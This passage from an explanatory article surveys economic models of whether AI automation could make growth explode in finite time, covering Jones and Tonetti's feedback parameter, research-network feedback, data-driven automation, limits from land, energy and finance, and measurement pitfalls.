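With a third of production automated, growth would become infinite in finite time at φ = 1 once machines did more than two thirds of research. At φ = 3, this would not happen even if machines did all research, unless they also did more than two thirds of production.

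A 1 percent improvement in technology may also directly raise output by more or less than 1 percent. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half of production and half of research, and φ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if the direct increase in output is more than half a percent.

The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the last step of the original proof of this result, leaving the condition unchanged. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's simpler proof of the same result.

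The threshold depends heavily on σ. If tasks are complements (σ below 1) and the automated share stays fixed below 100 percent, the remaining human work eventually limits growth and keeps it from exploding. If research tasks are substitutes (σ above 1), Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without new automation, because research no longer needs people. They consider σ below 1 the natural case, partly for this reason.

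### Jones and Tonetti's Φ

Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are complements, but their simulations can still explode because the automated share keeps rising. They work out whether growth explodes in the case where the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. They call the strength of the feedback Φ, as in the simple equation, and build it up as follows:

1. Output rises by 1 percent, so research spending also rises by 1 percent.
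2. The stock of ideas eventually rises by λ/φ percent. With λ = 1 and φ = 3, this is a third of a percent.
3. For each 1 percent more ideas, people get θ_L percent better at their tasks and machines get θ_K percent better.
4. Better machines raise output in proportion to the capital share s, and reinvestment multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − s).

Together these steps give

Φ = (λ/φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

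If Φ is above 1, each 1 percent rise in output eventually leads to a further rise of more than 1 percent, and growth explodes. With the January draft's numbers, Φ is (0.5 + 6.35 × 0.37/0.63)/3, or about 1.4. Jones and Tonetti put this value into the simple equation to show how slow such an explosion can be. Starting from growth of 1.4 percent a year,

t = 1 / (0.40 × 0.014) = about 178 years

The first doubling takes 43 years, and each one after that takes about 76 percent as long as the last.

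With the March draft's numbers, the main scenario no longer has a singularity in this case, and the 178-year calculation is gone.

| | January draft | March draft, main scenario | March draft, computer scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in machines from 1% more ideas (θ_K) | 6.35% | 4.13% | 9.96% |
| Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Initial growth per person | 1.4% a year | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
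| Date of infinite output from the simple equation | After 178 years | None | After about 22 years |

The last row is only a rough guide. In the full computer scenario, output takes about 40 years to become infinite rather than 22, because capital and ideas take time to build up. In January, the simple equation instead underestimated growth, giving 2.5 percent a year in 2100, while the full simulation reaches 4.3 percent, partly because productivity growth from other sources gradually recovers from a negative starting value.

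A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold. Below the threshold, output per person eventually grows by

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 percent, this gives growth of 9 percent a year if Φ is 0.9, 19 percent if it is 0.95 and 99 percent if it is 0.99. The March draft seems to have swapped two parameters that describe how quickly machines get worse at harder tasks. As printed, they would imply a capital share of 41 percent instead of 36, and a Φ of 1.13. The published value fits the parameters the other way round, so this is probably a misprint, but it shows that a small change in the parameters could turn steady growth into an explosion.

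Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation based on data:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Total output initially grows by 3 percent a year, people improve by 0.5 percent and the automation rate is 1.7 percent. In the next table, only σ or the automation rate changes.

| | Φ | Long-run growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.88 | 7% a year |
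| σ = 0.3 (March draft) | 0.98 | 41% a year |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.30 | Explodes |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.57 | 1.3% a year |

The approximation gives 0.98 for the main scenario instead of 0.95, and this small difference more than doubles long-run growth. The automation rate comes from a language model's answers, and the plausible values of σ lie on both sides of the threshold, so the data can't show whether this model predicts an explosion.

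A one-time boost to research productivity brings a singularity closer but doesn't change Φ, because each improvement still leads to the same percentage of further improvement. In January, Jones and Tonetti tested a permanent 25 percent boost, which raised output per person in 2040 from 4 percent above trend to 22 percent.

### Feedback between fields of research

A model with a single technology level does not show how progress in one field can help another. The model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) treats research as a network of fields, and this feedback between them is why growth can explode despite bottlenecks.

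An example with two fields shows why the connections between fields matter. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip quality. Suppose also that each doubling of AI labour eventually improves software by 0.7 doublings and chips by 0.6. If chips are held fixed, doubling AI labour makes software only 1.6 times as good, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last and progress slows. The same happens if only chips improve. If both improve, doubling AI labour leads to a further 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 doublings of AI labour, or about 2.5 times as much, so each round is larger than the last and progress explodes.

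A field that could not explode by itself can therefore be part of an explosion. A slow field can also hold back the others if they cannot progress without it.

The semi-endogenous equation shows how fast automation would have to advance when research tasks are complements. Suppose machines are plentiful and the number of human researchers is fixed. If people's share of research tasks shrinks by κ percent, research effort rises by about κ/(1 − σ) percent. With λ at 1, progress explodes if each 1 percent improvement in technology lets machines take over enough of the remaining tasks:

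κ > φ × (1 − σ)

The table converts this into the largest percentage of their previous research tasks that people could still be doing after technology has doubled.

| σ | φ = 1 | φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 35% |
| 2/3 | 79% | 50% |

For example, if people do 20 percent of research tasks, σ is 0.3 and φ is 3, their share must fall below about 4.7 percent by the time technology has doubled, and below 1.1 percent after another doubling. An explosion requires this decline to continue without end, so full automation and infinite technology arrive at the same time. If automation advanced by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how fast technology was improving, growth would stay steady.

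Jones and Tonetti's main scenario nearly meets this kind of condition. Ideas grow by 1 percent a year at first, while the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1.7 percent. People also get 0.5 percent better at their tasks, which lowers the required κ from 2.1 to 1.75. The computer scenario, at about 4 percent, is far above the threshold.

### Automation that depends on data

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), full automation does arrive in finite time. The share of tasks left to people is

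share left to people = (L / K) × D^(−η)

L is labour, K is capital and D is the stock of data. More capital per worker and more data both increase automation. If η were 0.5, doubling capital and data would reduce the share left to people to about 35 percent of what it was.

The economy produces both capital and data as it grows, so automation feeds itself. To prove that growth explodes, the paper considers an even poorer economy in which people produce nothing. In that economy, data still accumulates at least as fast as in the equation dD/dt = ω × D^(1+η), where ω is a constant. This is the same equation as before, with Φ = 1 + η, so data becomes infinite no later than

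1 / (ω × η × D^η)

years after the starting point, with D at its starting value. The original economy has workers as well, so it reaches full automation and infinite output at least as soon.

With any positive η, growth becomes infinite in finite time, which makes a singularity much easier to reach than in Jones and Tonetti's model. But the result assumes that more data and capital always let machines take over more of the remaining work. Some tasks may produce little useful data however large the economy becomes. For example, caring for a confused dementia patient overnight depends on the particular patient, so recordings of millions of factory shifts might not help much.

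### Land, energy and finance

Even an economy without human workers would need inputs that it cannot easily increase, such as land. If σ is 1 and land earns 5 percent of all income, Trammell and Korinek's version of Zeira's multiplier is 20, so technology improving by 1 percent a year would produce 20 percent annual growth. If machines also do research, a singularity is still possible with a fixed amount of land. By the same reasoning as before, machines would have to do more than φ × 5 percent of research, which is 15 percent when φ is 3.

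If land and everything else are complements, a fixed amount of land limits output unless technology makes each hectare more productive. Aghion and colleagues make the same argument about any essential input that is hard to improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of physics limit how much more they can improve. A plant that runs on steam at 600°C and releases waste heat at 20°C can turn at most 66 percent of the heat into electricity, however intelligent its designers are.

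Energy limits rule out infinite output, but they don't rule out several decades of extremely fast growth. The economy could build more power plants, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much power as people now use. If energy use rose by 30 percent a year, it would reach that level in about 35 years.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves its own intelligence until it becomes infinite. Output might hardly change if physical tasks are essential and the AI cannot make them more productive. Output also explodes if the AI can invent better ways of doing physical work without limit, but not if physical productivity has a maximum.

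Finance could be another limit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proves that capital can grow at most exponentially if investors will lend only up to a fixed multiple of existing capital and always charge interest. The paper also proposes estimating limits from the growth of chip factories, power supplies and the connections that carry data between chips. These limits are useful because researchers can measure them in advance. But exponential growth can still be very fast, and better software can make existing chips more productive.

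### Running out of ideas

Research may also get harder too quickly for growth to explode. Aghion and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, though an AI that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. The second is that the easy discoveries may be gone, in which case AI faces the same problem as human researchers. Aghion and colleagues compare AI in this case to a better fisherman who still can't add fish to the pond.

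A higher φ makes an explosion harder but not impossible. In the threshold table, growth can explode at φ = 3 if machines do 80 percent of production and more than 60 percent of research. But if technology has an absolute limit, output can't become infinite unless some other input does.

Even so, such a limit may make little difference to most of the path. If the economy with Φ = 2 and initial growth of 2 percent follows the equation until output has risen 10,000-fold and then stops growing, it reaches that limit less than two days before output would have become infinite. In practice growth would slow as output approached the limit, but the transition could still be fast if the limit is distant.

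Aghion and colleagues add an objection about incentives. Suppose each innovation has one step that AI can do and another that needs human researchers, and each new product makes the previous one obsolete. If AI makes innovations arrive almost immediately after one another, nobody has time to profit from one, so companies stop paying for the human step and progress slows. This objection is weaker if governments pay for research, and it does not apply once AI can do both steps.

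### Looking for signs of a singularity

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether the data showed signs of an approaching singularity, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Since then, labour's share of income in the United States has fallen, which fits an approaching singularity, but computers' share has also fallen, which does not.

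These tests are weak in the early stages of an explosion. With Φ at 1.4 and initial growth at 1.4 percent, growth after 20 years is only about 1.6 percent a year. Recessions and recoveries would easily hide such a small change. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the equation alone can't determine how early anyone could distinguish such a path from steady growth, how uncertain the date is, or how delays in deploying AI would affect it.

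Because of how governments measure growth, an explosion in what the economy can produce might not appear as an explosion in GDP. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that measured growth can slow down even if productive capacity grows much faster. Measured growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose an economy produces one good, and its output grows by 10 percent a year. Then its growth rises to 30 percent, but people start spending 90 percent of their income on a new good whose output grows by 2 percent. Measured growth falls to 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 percent.

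### Why modellers do not expect infinite output

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes an earlier model in which AI does all AI research and progress becomes infinite on a definite date. The researchers who built that model treat the date as the point where it breaks down, not as a prediction of infinite progress. Any real economy has limited materials and energy, and every experiment, factory and training run takes time. The equations leave out these limits because they barely matter while growth is slow, but close to the date they matter more than anything the equations include.

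In the best-known prediction of this kind, made in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve solves the simple equation with Φ = 2. Starting from the 3 billion people alive in 1960, it passes 12 billion around 2010, when the actual population was about 7 billion. Population growth began to slow within a decade of the prediction, mainly because people were having fewer children.
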